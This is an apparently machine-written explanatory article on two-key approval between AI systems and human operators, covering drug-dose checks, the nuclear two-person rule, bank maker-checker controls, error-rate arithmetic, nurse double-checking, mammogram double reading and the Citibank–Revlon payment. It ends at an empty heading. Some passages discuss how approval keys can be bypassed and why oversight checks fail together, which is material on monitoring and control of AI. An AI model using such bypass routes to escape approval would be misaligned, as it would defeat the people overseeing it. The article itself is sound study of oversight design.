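# Two-key checking between AI systems and human operators in high-stakes work

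## What is two-key checking between an AI system and a human?

Under two-key checking, an action takes effect only if both a human and an AI system approve it, whichever of them proposed it. The image comes from American missile silos, where two people must each turn a key. Hospitals and banks have long used similar checks between people. AI systems now draft prescriptions, payments and software changes, and can also check those that people draft, so a person and a machine could in principle each hold one key.

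Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to draft drug orders, and a clinician must approve each order before a nurse can give the drug. A patient weighing 60 kilograms needs an antibiotic that doctors normally give at 5 milligrams per kilogram, so the system proposes 300 milligrams. The clinician sees from the morning's blood test that the patient's kidneys are clearing drugs too slowly and lowers the dose to 200 milligrams. The AI system must then approve the new dose before the pharmacy releases the drug. If the clinician accidentally types 2,000, the system withholds approval, the clinician notices the extra zero, and the corrected order goes through.

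The party that proposes an action is the *proposer* and the party that must approve it is the *checker*, so the clinician and the AI system swapped roles halfway through. The *human key* is the clinician's power to withhold approval, and the *AI key* is the system's. Each key can only block an action, so the clinician cannot order 200 milligrams alone and the AI system cannot restore its 300. If they keep disagreeing, the patient gets no antibiotic, which may be the worst outcome for someone with a serious infection. Such schemes therefore need *arbitration*, a decision by a further person or panel when a case is in dispute or someone refers it for review. Here, a senior pharmacist might decide.

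Even when both parties have agreed on the drug and the patient, the exact order needs a fresh approval, because approving only a goal, such as treating the infection, would allow almost any dose. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture notes on controlling AI agents, ties each approval to one exact action. The software computes a short fingerprint of the order's full contents, and the approval includes that fingerprint, the approver's identity and an expiry time, which is 15 minutes in the example. If even one digit of the order changes, the fingerprint no longer matches and the approval is void. Just before acting, the software also checks that the facts behind the approval still hold, so a new kidney result that arrives between the signature and the injection would send the order back. If nobody is available to approve the order, the software does not act.

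### What counts as a check

Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020), in *What are we doing when we double check?*, define a check as a comparison of information from two or more sources. A machine can perform one, they note, as when a barcode scanner matches a drug to a prescription. They separate this from a plausibility review, in which a professional weighs an order against his or her own knowledge. By these definitions, catching an order for 2,000 milligrams when the dosing table allows a few hundred is a check, while realising that a patient with failing kidneys needs less of the drug is a plausibility review. They argue that people probably switch badly between the two, because checking takes mechanical attention and reviewing takes thought. Two-key checking needs both, although people usually use the word "check" for either one.

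It also matters when the clinician sees the AI system's proposal. In an *independent check*, the clinician works out a dose from the weight and the blood test and writes it down before opening the proposal to compare. In a *primed check*, the clinician sees 300 milligrams first and asks whether it looks right. Hospital researchers use "primed" in much the same way. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), a study of children's wards, classed a check as primed if one nurse shared information that might influence the other.

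Priming can lead to confirmation bias, the habit of finding what one expects to find. A related problem is *deference*, approving something because the other party proposed it. Researchers call deference towards machines *automation bias*. Repetition makes these problems worse by causing *approval fatigue*, the decline in scrutiny when a person has to approve many actions, most of them harmless. For example, a clinician who has accepted two hundred sound proposals may barely read the next one.

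Pfeiffer and colleagues would drop the word "primed" because anyone who compares two figures has to read one of them first. They argue that a comparison can therefore never be fully independent, while a calculation or a count can. They are right about comparisons, and this limits what two-key checking can achieve. A clinician can calculate a dose in a minute without seeing the first answer, but hardly anybody will write a second version of a 500-line software change just to compare it with the first, so checks on that sort of work will mostly be primed.

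If the blood test never reached the AI system's records, the system will calculate 300 milligrams again when it checks the clinician's 200, and it will refuse the clinician's figure for the same reason its first proposal was wrong. This is a *false block*, in which the checker refuses or delays a correct action. Clinicians also produce false blocks when they turn down good proposals. The same system would still help catch the slip that turned 200 into 2,000, because spotting that takes no knowledge of the patient's kidneys.

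A refusal matters more when the other party cannot ignore it. A *soft stop* is a warning that the user can override, and a *hard stop* is a block that the user cannot override alone. Medical usage varies slightly. In *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a soft stop usually requires only an acknowledgement, and a hard stop may lift once the prescriber has taken a significant step, such as calling a pharmacist, who in effect acts as an arbiter. *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders*, a review that covers software for discouraging needless scans, describes two kinds of warning that a doctor can override. It calls those that need only a click "passive alerts" and uses "soft stop" for those that require the doctor to give a reason.

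So only a hard stop gives the AI system a key. With a soft stop it can only warn, and clinicians often disregard the warning. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites a finding that they overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. Hard stops, however, risk delaying care. The same review describes an alert, close to a hard stop, that caused clinically important delays to patients' treatment.

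### From missile silos to computer security

The US military's version is the two-person rule, or Two-Person Concept. According to the US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), it is meant to stop anyone working alone on a nuclear weapon from carrying out an "incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains that silo designers enforced the rule by setting the two keys too far apart for one person to turn both within the short time allowed.

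The rule requires each member of the pair to know the task's safety requirements, be able to detect an incorrect act promptly, and step in at once to stop one. Two people who hold only interim certification cannot form a pair. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) still includes two-person teams, and it bars from them anyone with access to a category of secrets that includes ways of bypassing a weapon's protections. It also names the president as the sole authority for using nuclear weapons, so two-key checking covers the handling of weapons and the carrying out of orders, but not the order itself.

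Banks call the two roles *maker* and *checker*. *Why Dual Approval Matters* (Kayhan, 2024) describes Citi's system for business customers, in which one person creates a payment request and another approves it. The customer chooses which types and sizes of payment need this second approval. Kayhan recommends having at least three possible approvers for each payment, so that it isn't delayed when someone is on holiday. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Internal Control Framework* requires banks to have such controls under the "four-eyes" principle, which includes double signatures and dual control of assets.

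In computer security, this idea is called *dual authorization*. The US standards agency NIST includes it in SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls, as a mechanism that requires two authorized individuals to approve a command before it runs. NIST says organizations should consider the risk of such mechanisms "when immediate responses are necessary to ensure public and environmental safety". An earlier edition, whose wording Tenable's *AC 3(2)* reproduces, did not require dual authorization in those situations. The US Air Force also lets crews depart from the two-person rule when an emergency immediately threatens people or the security of a weapon, but a war exercise does not count as such an emergency.

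Many medical emergencies leave no time for a second approval. A patient who collapses with a severe allergic reaction, for example, needs adrenaline immediately. For emergencies, UT Austin recommends a "break-glass" path, which bypasses the check but requires stronger proof of identity, keeps a more detailed log and triggers a review afterwards.

In all of these schemes, people hold both keys. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, apply dual authorization to AI companies, especially to operations on the files that hold a model's learned parameters, and they also intend the approvers to be people. NIST is preparing adaptations for AI in *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* ("Super Intelligence" has been the US government's official term for AI since September 2026). These should eventually cover AI agents, but by October 2026 NIST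 had published only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, so the two approvers in the catalogue are still human.

### Mistakes, rogues and responsibility

The Air Force's wording combines two purposes, since an incorrect act may be an honest mistake, while an unauthorized procedure may be the work of a rogue insider. NIST gives only insider threats as the reason for dual authorization, and Thiergart and colleagues also want to ensure that no single compromised person can act alone. Kayhan covers both purposes, listing mistyped account numbers alongside internal fraud and stolen passwords.

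These purposes call for different designs. Two dishonest key holders can collude, so NIST suggests rotating the people who hold the keys. Rotation does little to catch a mistake that any competent colleague would also miss. The checker can catch that kind of mistake only by knowing or examining something the proposer did not.

A second signature may also exist to settle who is responsible. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnographic study of children's wards, describes nurses who made primed checks because a rule required two of them to sign for each medicine. The researchers judged the process "performative at best". One nurse saw no reason to repeat it for a familiar dose: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". The signatures satisfied the rule, but the second nurse might have caught nothing. Zhao, Liu and colleagues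 (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, warn that double-checking can also shift responsibility between the two checkers and make each of them less attentive.

The concern here is honest mistakes, and insiders and responsibility matter where they affect how many mistakes get caught. But as in security, a key offers no protection if the other party can bypass it. In *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) work out which parties, acting together, can bring about an action when updates, overrides and recovery procedures count as possible routes. In their analysis of a protocol from the security company Havenlon, where they work, the ordinary route needs five separately controlled parties, but replacing a certificate opens a route that needs three. Similarly, if a hospital clinician can raise the AI system's dose limit, switch the system off or write the order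 on paper, the clinician can act without the AI system's approval even when policy requires it.

Two checks that are each sound can also fail together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that having more than one check provides little assurance when the checks share a data source or a mistaken assumption. If a patient's record gives the wrong weight, the clinician and the AI system will both calculate the wrong dose and approve it. *Shared blind spots*, the kinds of error that both proposer and checker tend to miss, limit how many errors a second approval can stop, however careful each party is individually.

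### Four arrangements

Most real systems give a key to one side only, or to neither.

| Arrangement | In the dose case | Who can stop whom |
|---|---|---|
| Human approves AI | The system proposes 300 mg, and nothing happens until the clinician agrees | The human can stop the AI system |
| AI warns human | The clinician orders 2,000 mg and can dismiss the warning that appears | Neither can stop the other; the human decides |
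| AI can block human | The clinician orders 2,000 mg, and the order waits for a correction or a pharmacist's ruling | The AI system can stop the human |
| Full mutual approval | Each must approve the other's dose, and every later change to it | Each can stop the other |

Full mutual approval is rare. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) classified 54 experimental studies by the work that each side did. The AI system advised others in 32 studies and managed them in 2, whereas people managed in 20 and advised in 4. In 18 studies, the person's job was to accept or reject the AI system's recommendation and make the final decision. The count covers only research labelled as human-AI teaming, much of which takes place in computer games, so it is good evidence of what experimenters have studied but weak evidence of what hospitals and banks have installed.

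Part of the reason is principle. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) argues that human control over AI means a physician's revision must take effect when the physician disputes a diagnostic system's conclusion, and that an algorithm that overrules the revision undermines the idea of human control. Legal duties of human oversight also concern the human key. One can reply that an AI key only holds an order back, and that people still make the final decision as long as a pharmacist can release it. The clinician loses the power to act alone, which a two-nurse rule already takes away from nurses. Still, a hospital has to be willing to let a machine delay a doctor, even though the machine will sometimes be wrong.

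Evidence on mutual approval therefore has to come from the other three arrangements. Studies of people approving AI proposals are relevant to the human key, and studies of warnings and blocks to the AI key. Combining their findings may not accurately predict how mutual approval works. For example, a clinician who knows that the AI system will inspect every change may take less care in making it, and a study of either key alone could easily miss that.

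## How many errors can a second approval stop?

Under two-key checking, a wrong action takes effect only if one party proposes it and the other approves it. So the rate at which wrong actions take effect is the proposer's error rate multiplied by the chance that the checker approves a wrong action.

Suppose the AI system in a hospital proposes 10,000 drug orders and 200 of them (2 per cent) are wrong. A clinician who catches 80 per cent of the wrong orders stops 160 and lets 40 through, which cuts the rate of wrong orders from 2 per cent to 0.4 per cent. A clinician who mostly defers to the system and catches only 30 per cent lets 140 through. The hospital's records would look the same either way, since every order that reached a patient would carry two approvals.

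The hospital could improve on these results without a checker if it cut the system's error rate to 0.4 per cent. Because the system's error rate and the checker's miss rate multiply, halving either one halves the number of wrong orders that get through.

### Rare errors and false blocks

Checkers also refuse correct orders. If the careful clinician refuses 3 per cent of the 9,800 correct orders, that adds 294 mistaken refusals to the 160 justified ones, so nearly two-thirds of the refusals would be wrong.

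If the AI system improves until only 0.2 per cent of its orders, 20 in all, are wrong, the same clinician correctly blocks 16 orders and wrongly blocks about 299. Only one refusal in twenty is now right because, although the clinician's judgement is as good as before, there are far fewer errors to find.

People tend to overlook how much depends on this *base rate*, the share of all cases in which something is wrong. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates the mistake with a medical test that is right for 99 per cent of sick people and 99 per cent of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill.

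Axelsson wrote about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. In the article's example, a small organisation records a million log entries a day, and two break-ins affect about ten entries each. If the software caught every break-in, about two thirds of its alarms would be real if it also flagged one in 100,000 harmless entries, but only about 2 per cent would be real if it flagged one in 1,000. No experiments had tested how many false alarms security staff would tolerate, but Axelsson drew on research in power stations and other plants to argue that most operators would lose faith in a device once half its alarms were false.

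In the hospital with 20 wrong orders, a clinician who caught all of them would stop only four more than before, and would still refuse 299 correct orders. For half the refusals to be right at the original catch rate of 16 wrong orders, the clinician could refuse only 16 of the 9,980 correct ones, or 0.16 per cent. Designers can make an AI checker refuse less often, but it will then usually miss more errors. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, point out that designers can set this trade-off in a machine, but that it may be hard to train people to make one kind of mistake rather than the other.

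Two-key checking becomes harder to justify as proposers improve, because the checker has fewer errors to stop but still blocks about as many correct proposals as before. More of its refusals are therefore mistaken, so the proposer has good reason to doubt each one.

### Why separate checks fail together

These calculations use a single catch rate for all errors, but some errors are much harder to spot than others. In a group of patients who each have a test result that should change their dose, half might have the result at the top of the record and half might have it buried in a letter from another hospital. If each party misses 2 per cent of the easy results and 38 per cent of the hard ones, its average miss rate is 20 per cent.

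Even when the two parties work separately, 0.04 per cent of the easy results and 14.44 per cent of the hard ones are missed by both, or 7.24 per cent overall. That is nearly twice the 4 per cent given by multiplying their average miss rates.

Ninety-five per cent of the proposer's errors fall on the hard cases, where the checker is also weak. A checker who would catch 80 per cent of errors spread evenly across all cases therefore catches only 64 per cent of those the proposer makes. A hospital that tested its checkers by planting errors at random would overestimate how many errors they catch. It would learn more by testing them on the proposer's real mistakes.

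The general formula needs two quantities for each case. Let *p* be the chance that the proposer gets the case wrong, and *m* the chance that the checker would then approve the wrong action. If, within any one case, the checker's mistakes don't depend on the proposer's, then across all cases:

**rate of wrong actions carried out = average *p* × average *m* + covariance of *p* and *m***

The covariance measures whether *p* and *m* rise and fall together. It is positive if the cases that are hard for the proposer also tend to be hard for the checker, as happens when they share blind spots, and negative if those cases tend to be easy for the checker. In the example, it adds 3.24 percentage points to the 4 per cent.

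Eckhardt and Lee (1985) derived this result for two parties who find the same cases hard, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They worked on software for uses such as flight control, where engineers hoped to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write them to the same specification. They imagined picking programs at random from all those that programmers might write, and defined an input's difficulty as the proportion of these programs that fail on it.

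For any one input, two programs picked in this way fail independently. But across all inputs, the chance that both fail is the square of the average difficulty plus the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs from one input to another. The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard, so in practice separately written programs will fail together more often than multiplying their average failure rates predicts. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins that each land tails 40 per cent of the time under one condition and 60 per cent under another. If someone picks the condition at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26 per cent of the time rather than 25.

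The gap can be far larger when errors are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which a program fails on 0.58 per cent of inputs. Multiplying the failure rates of two such programs suggests that both will fail on about 0.003 per cent of inputs, but the true figure is 0.37 per cent, roughly a hundred times higher. No program fails on the most common input, which makes up 99 per cent of the total, and most of the failures come from two rare inputs on which more than half of the programs fail. Much high-stakes work probably has a similar pattern, with long runs of routine cases and a few strange ones that nearly everyone gets wrong.

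Experiments with real programs support the model. Littlewood and colleagues describe one by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 separately written programs on a million test cases. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even so, groups of three that decided by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. A second check can therefore be well worth having even when multiplying the error rates badly overstates its value.

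### When the checker has different weaknesses

In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs written by different methods, so that an input could be hard for one and easy for the other. The covariance can then be negative. If the proposer misses 38 per cent of one half of the test results and 2 per cent of the other half, and the checker does the reverse, both parties miss 0.76 per cent of the results, compared with 4 per cent if their misses were independent.

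A clinician and an AI system might complement each other like this on some errors, as they did with the failing kidneys and the extra zero in the antibiotic example. But both may struggle with a patient who has an unusual combination of illnesses. How much their errors overlap has to be measured.

Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation for two sets of experimental programs. It was positive for Knight and Leveson's programs and negative for programs from an experiment in which researchers had planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues called the negative case "rather a contrived one" and saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

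A checker can also be poor even if its weaknesses differ from the proposer's. For example, a checker might miss 60 per cent of the easy results and 40 per cent of the hard ones. Unlike the proposer, it does worse on the easy cases, so the covariance is negative. Yet it and the proposer both miss 8.2 per cent of the results, compared with 7.24 per cent for two parties with identical weaknesses. A hospital choosing a checker should look mainly at how well it does on the cases the proposer gets wrong.

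Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied the covariance formula to a specialist reading breast X-rays with the help of software that marks suspicious areas. The formula would fit if the specialist searched each X-ray before looking at the marks, but Strigini and colleagues doubted that specialists would reliably do this. They therefore built another model, better suited to primed checks, in which the specialist's chance of missing a cancer depends on whether the software has marked it.

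They illustrated this with made-up but realistic figures. On easy cases, the specialist misses 14 per cent of the cancers that the software has marked and 18 per cent of those it hasn't. On hard cases, these figures are 40 and 90 per cent. Nine cancers in ten are easy cases, but improving the software on the hard ones helps more. Cutting the software's misses on hard cases by 90 per cent lowers the specialist's overall miss rate from 18.9 to 17.1 per cent. The same improvement on easy cases lowers it only to 18.7 per cent, because the specialist finds most of those cancers anyway.

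The figure of 7.24 per cent assumes independent checks. If a primed checker copied the proposer, both would miss the full 20 per cent, and the second approval would stop no additional errors.

### Requiring both approvals, or either

A checker's refusals follow directly from the rule that both parties must approve. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied how an organisation's structure affects its mistakes when its members sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. They compared *hierarchies*, in which everyone must approve a project, with *polyarchies*, in which any one member can approve it. Two-key checking is a hierarchy with two members.

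Suppose a third party submits the original 10,000 orders, of which 200 are wrong. Two checkers judge them independently, and all the orders are equally hard to judge. Each checker approves 20 per cent of the wrong orders and refuses 3 per cent of the correct ones.

| Rule | Wrong orders carried out | Correct orders refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| One checker decides | 40 | 294 |
| Both must approve | 8 | 579 |
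| Either may approve | 72 | 9 |

Requiring both approvals stops 32 more wrong orders than a single checker would, but it also blocks 285 more correct ones. On these figures, the second approval is worthwhile only if carrying out a wrong order does at least nine times as much harm as refusing a correct one. That might be true of a drug that can kill at the wrong dose, but it is unlikely for a mild painkiller. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz also include the cost of each extra evaluation.

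Shared errors make two checkers behave more like one. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) adds correlated errors to Sah and Stiglitz's approach. In its model, when every member must approve a proposal, more bad proposals pass as members' errors on them become more correlated. Correlated errors on good proposals do less harm under the same rule, because when members wrongly refuse the same proposals, the group refuses fewer in total. If the correlation were nearly perfect, a fixed group would do no better than a single member under any voting rule.

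### Errors that never reach the checker

Two keys cannot stop an *error of omission*, a failure to do something that was needed. If a patient has an infection and neither the clinician nor the AI system proposes an antibiotic, there is no order to approve or refuse. The formula for wrong actions carried out excludes these cases. A hospital that counted only wrong doses might see its figures improve while more patients went without treatment, especially if false blocks discouraged clinicians from ordering drugs in doubtful cases.

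Correctly blocking an error can also lead to an omission. When the checker stops a wrong dose, the patient still needs the right one and will miss it unless someone proposes it.

The other party can help with omissions only by making its own proposals. If the clinician and the AI system both look for untreated infections, an infected patient goes without a treatment proposal only when both miss the infection. The covariance formula then applies to the infections they miss, so both may miss those with unusual symptoms. Each may also rely on the other to speak up. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of an operator who fails to react to a dangerous situation because the computer raised no alarm.

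Some organisations can avoid this problem by requiring approval for inaction too. In breast screening, a clinic could require both a specialist and an AI system to approve sending a patient home without further tests. The clinic would then miss a cancer only if both made a mistake. This works because the clinic makes one decision about every patient. On an ordinary ward, nobody could approve withholding each of the countless treatments a patient is not receiving.

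### When the proposer takes less care

All these calculations hold the proposer's error rate fixed, but a clinician who knows that an AI system will inspect every order may check it less carefully before sending it. If the clinician's error rate doubles from 2 to 4 per cent, a checker that catches 80 per cent of errors lets through 80 wrong orders in 10,000 instead of 40. Patients are still better off than with no checker, and would be until the error rate reached 10 per cent. With a checker that catches only 30 per cent, an error rate of 2.9 per cent is enough to cancel the benefit.

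The clinician also has less to gain from being careful. With a checker that catches 80 per cent of errors, the clinician has to avoid five errors, rather than one, to spare one patient a wrong dose. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) contains a related result about finding errors. In its model, a more precise checker usually reduces the number of errors that extra capability would remove, with exceptions only when fewer than half of the errors are being caught.

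The checker may also become less careful. Strigini and colleagues suggest that specialists might unconsciously pay less attention as their software improves, although cancers are so rare in screening that specialists might not notice the improvement.

How much a second approval helps depends heavily on which errors people stop guarding against. A clinician who no longer rereads orders for extra zeros adds little risk if the AI system catches nearly all of them. But if the clinician stops looking up kidney results that the system cannot see, the system will approve the resulting errors.

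## How well do two-person checks work among humans?

Hospitals in the United States began asking a second nurse to check drug doses in the 1960s, borrowing the idea of redundancy from engineering. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) says that the practice then spread around the world without anyone testing whether it reduced errors on real wards. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) reports that English hospitals double-check many medicines, although regulations require it only for intravenous drugs and those that need complex calculations.

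### Nurses checking each other's doses

The most detailed field evidence comes from *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, which followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney in 2016. Trained observers, who could not see the patients' charts, shadowed the nurses and recorded what they gave in each of 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer who did not know which doses had a second check later compared these records with the charts. The reviewer counted every departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except doses given at the wrong time.

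Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses and included a flow chart of who should do what. The nurses made an independent check for 36 of these doses (1.0 per cent) and a primed check for 3,296 (92.5 per cent). The other 231 got an incomplete check or none.

Double-checked doses had 72 errors per 100, and the rest had 71. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds of an error were 0.89 times as high with a double check as without one. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.21, so the true effect could range from a 35 per cent cut in the odds to a 21 per cent rise. The range is wide because so few doses went without a full check. The effect of a second nurse who caught 80 per cent of errors would have been clear in these figures, but the effect of one who caught 10 per cent might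 not have been.

For the remaining 1,577 doses, mostly lower-risk medicines such as vitamins and skin creams, nurses could decide whether to ask for a second check. They asked for one on 416 doses, about a quarter, and the odds of an error were 0.71 times as high with a check as without (0.54 to 0.95). Most of the difference came from nurses giving the wrong amount less often.

One explanation is that nurses request voluntary checks when they need them. A nurse who is unsure of a calculation asks a colleague to check it, and the colleague has a reason to look carefully. This is consistent with the finding that nurses with less than two years' experience were the most likely to ask. But nurses also asked more often when they were not juggling another task, and an unhurried nurse makes fewer mistakes anyway. The researchers adjusted for multitasking and experience, but they could not adjust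 for how conscientious each nurse was, and conscientious nurses may be more likely to ask.

Independence cannot explain the voluntary checks' better result, because only seven of the 416 were independent. The confidence intervals of the two results also overlap so much that chance could easily explain the gap between 0.89 and 0.71, so the study doesn't show that voluntary checks work better than compulsory ones.

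Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, or 107 hours per thousand doses. These figures don't include the time spent finding a second nurse.

Earlier research is limited. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review, found thirteen studies and rated three as good. One of the three observed 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital and found that double-checked doses had less than half the odds of an error. Another reported only how often nurses followed the double-checking policy. The third was a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses. Two thirds of the pairs told to double-check missed a planted dose error, compared with 91 per cent of those told to single-check, but with so few pairs, chance could explain the difference. None of the thirteen studies measured harm to patients.

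In 2026, Westbrook's research group published the first trial of properly independent checks. In two-hour simulations with errors planted among the doses, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs, and every pair used both single checking and independent double-checking. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3 per cent of the errors, and pairs checking independently caught 77.7 per cent. If the two nurses' misses had been unrelated, pairs would have caught about 89 per cent, so the second nurse added about half the expected improvement.

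All of that gain came from experienced nurses, who caught 63.2 per cent of errors alone and 82.5 per cent in pairs. Nurses with under five years' experience caught 73.0 per cent alone and 67.0 per cent in pairs, a difference small enough to be chance. Pairing didn't help them partly because of *social loafing*, the tendency to put less effort into shared work. They caught 26 per cent more errors when checking alone than when making the first of two checks. A proposer can therefore relax because a checker is waiting, at least in a simulation.

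Westbrook wants hospitals to drop compulsory double checks and let nurses judge when they need one. One American children's intensive care unit did this for high-risk drugs, and over 40 months and 4,417 patients it saw no rise in deaths, length of stay or staff-reported errors. Staff reports usually miss many errors, though. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the US Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) accepts that good studies are scarce but still defends independent checks in selected cases, such as high-risk drugs. Nobody has shown that independent checks fail on a real ward, mainly because nurses there rarely make them.

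Zhao and colleagues reviewed fourteen studies of whether nurses follow double-checking rules and how hospitals might improve compliance. Interruptions, heavy workloads and crowded medication rooms made checking harder, and often no second nurse was available. Nurses also skipped checks they thought unnecessary, such as when they knew the drug well, and junior nurses hesitated to challenge senior ones. In one British children's hospital, nurses double-checked eleven of fifteen steps at least 90 per cent of the time, but they independently checked the dose calculation, where a second calculation would probably help most, in only 30 per cent of cases.

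Oncology nurses in one survey supported double-checking but also saw its faults. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer, 2018) surveyed 274 nurses at three Swiss hospitals. Ninety-two per cent thought the extra safety justified the resources, yet 45 per cent agreed that two people sometimes make the same mistake during a check, and 28 per cent said the check was often a superficial routine. Only 15 per cent said they sometimes relied too much on the second person, but 30 per cent said some of their colleagues did.

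### Two readers for every mammogram

The evidence for adding a second person is stronger in breast screening. In England, two specialists examine each woman's mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and each decides whether to recall her for further tests (some programmes have since tried an AI system as one of the two readers). If they disagree, a third reader or a group decides. In *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018), Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed a year of records from 33 centres, covering 805,206 women.

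| Rule | Women recalled | Share of all women |
|---|---:|---:|
| First reader decides alone | 38,295 | 4.76% |
| Either reader can recall | 49,857 | 6.19% |
| Two readers, with arbitration | 32,863 | 4.08% |

The centres found 7,055 cancers, and only the second reader had spotted 627 of them (8.9 per cent). Double reading with arbitration found more cancers than the first reader alone would have, and recalled about 5,400 fewer women.

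If the centres had used Sah and Stiglitz's voting rule that requires both readers to agree on a recall, they would have missed all 627 of the extra cancers. Under the other rule, which lets either reader recall a woman, nearly 17,000 more women would have come back for tests. Arbitration avoids the choice between these rules by giving disputed cases another look. There are few such cases. The two readers disagreed about roughly one woman in thirty in a larger set of records from the same programme.

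*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* describes a Dutch programme that used no arbitration and recalled every woman whom either reader wanted to see. Among 99,013 mammograms, the second reader found 82 more cancers but caused 530 more recalls of women who did not have cancer.

The English figures probably overstate the benefit of double reading somewhat. The extra cancers were smaller and more often confined to the milk ducts, and some might never have harmed the woman. If a first reader flagged a cancer and arbitration wrongly dismissed it, the screening records would not count it among the cancers found, so the net gain may be below 627. In *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?*, Yee reports that the researchers also cautioned that someone reading alone might not behave like a first reader on a team. If first readers make less effort,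 as the young nurses did, a specialist working alone might miss fewer cancers than the comparison implies.

Even so, the second reader clearly finds cancers that the first has missed, whereas the benefit of the second nurse is hard to detect. Hiding the first opinion from the second reader explains only part of this difference. Yee notes that only 12 of the 33 centres did so. Researchers later compared the two arrangements across 1.1 million women in the English programme. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman at her first screening, the second reader agreed about 75 per cent of the time if the first opinion was visible and 70 per cent if it was hidden. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, hiding the opinion made no difference to how often the second reader recommended recall, and the overall cancer detection rates were similar. Centres chose their own arrangement, so other differences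 between them may have affected these results. In the Netherlands, again without arbitration, hiding the opinion seemed to matter more. The programme detected 83 per cent of cancers when the opinion was hidden and 76 per cent when it was visible.

The English second readers always had to examine the images and enter their own decision, whether or not they could see a colleague's opinion. By contrast, two nurses who talk through a check together reach a single answer, and both sign it.

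Disagreeing is also easier for a mammogram reader than for a nurse. A junior nurse who doubts a senior colleague's dose has to say so face to face, while other patients wait. A reader enters a different answer and the case goes to arbitration, so neither reader has to persuade the other. Readers are also well practised, since the programme requires each of them to examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year.

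Some of the contrast may come from how the checks are measured. Screening centres store both readers' decisions, so researchers can count what the second reader added. When a nurse notices a colleague's mistake and the colleague corrects it without reporting it, there is no record that the check worked. Researchers then have to compare checked doses with unchecked ones, which is a much less sensitive test.

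### The payment that three people approved

Extra approvers add little if they all misunderstand the same thing. On 11 August 2020 Citibank, which administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. It sent them about $900 million instead, most of it repayment of the loan itself, which was not due until 2023.

Judge Jesse Furman reconstructed how this happened in his February 2021 opinion. Some lenders were leaving the loan, and the easiest way to handle this in Citibank's software was to enter the transaction as though Revlon were repaying all the lenders. Staff then had to divert the principal, the sum originally lent, to an internal "wash account" to keep it inside the bank. For such payments, Citibank used a "six-eye" procedure, which adds a senior manager's final approval to the usual maker and checker.

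The screen had three relevant fields, labelled "front", "fund" and "principal". According to the manual, staff had to enter the wash account in all three to keep the principal in the bank. The maker entered it only under "principal". The maker, the checker and the manager all believed that this was enough, an understandable mistake given the label. Both reviewers found the wash account where they expected it and approved the payment. The software warned that money would leave the bank but gave no amount, and all three expected some money to leave because they were paying interest.

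This is a nearly pure example of a shared blind spot, and a fourth colleague with the same belief would also have approved the payment. Comparing totals would have worked better. If the software displayed the total it was about to send, a checker who had separately worked out that $7.8 million should leave the bank could have compared the two figures without understanding the three fields.

Citibank discovered the error the next day. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, according to the law firm Choate, but others who had received more than $500 million refused. Furman ruled that they could keep the money, but an appeals court vacated the ruling in September 2022.

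Judge Furman reasoned, in a passage quoted by Financial Advisor magazine, that the six-eye process had "generally been successful" because such a mistake was unprecedented. That is weak evidence that the checks work. Huge errors may be rare because makers seldom commit them, not because checkers catch them, and a smaller mistaken payment that the recipient returns is unlikely to reach court.

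## How well do people catch an AI system's errors?

People who check AI systems often approve errors that they know enough to spot. They do this even though rejecting an AI system's draft doesn't risk an argument or offence, as challenging a senior colleague may for a junior nurse. In tests where researchers knew which outputs were wrong, the share of errors that people caught ranged from 14 to 82 per cent, and the same doctors could be good at catching one kind of error and poor at catching another.

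### A fluent first answer

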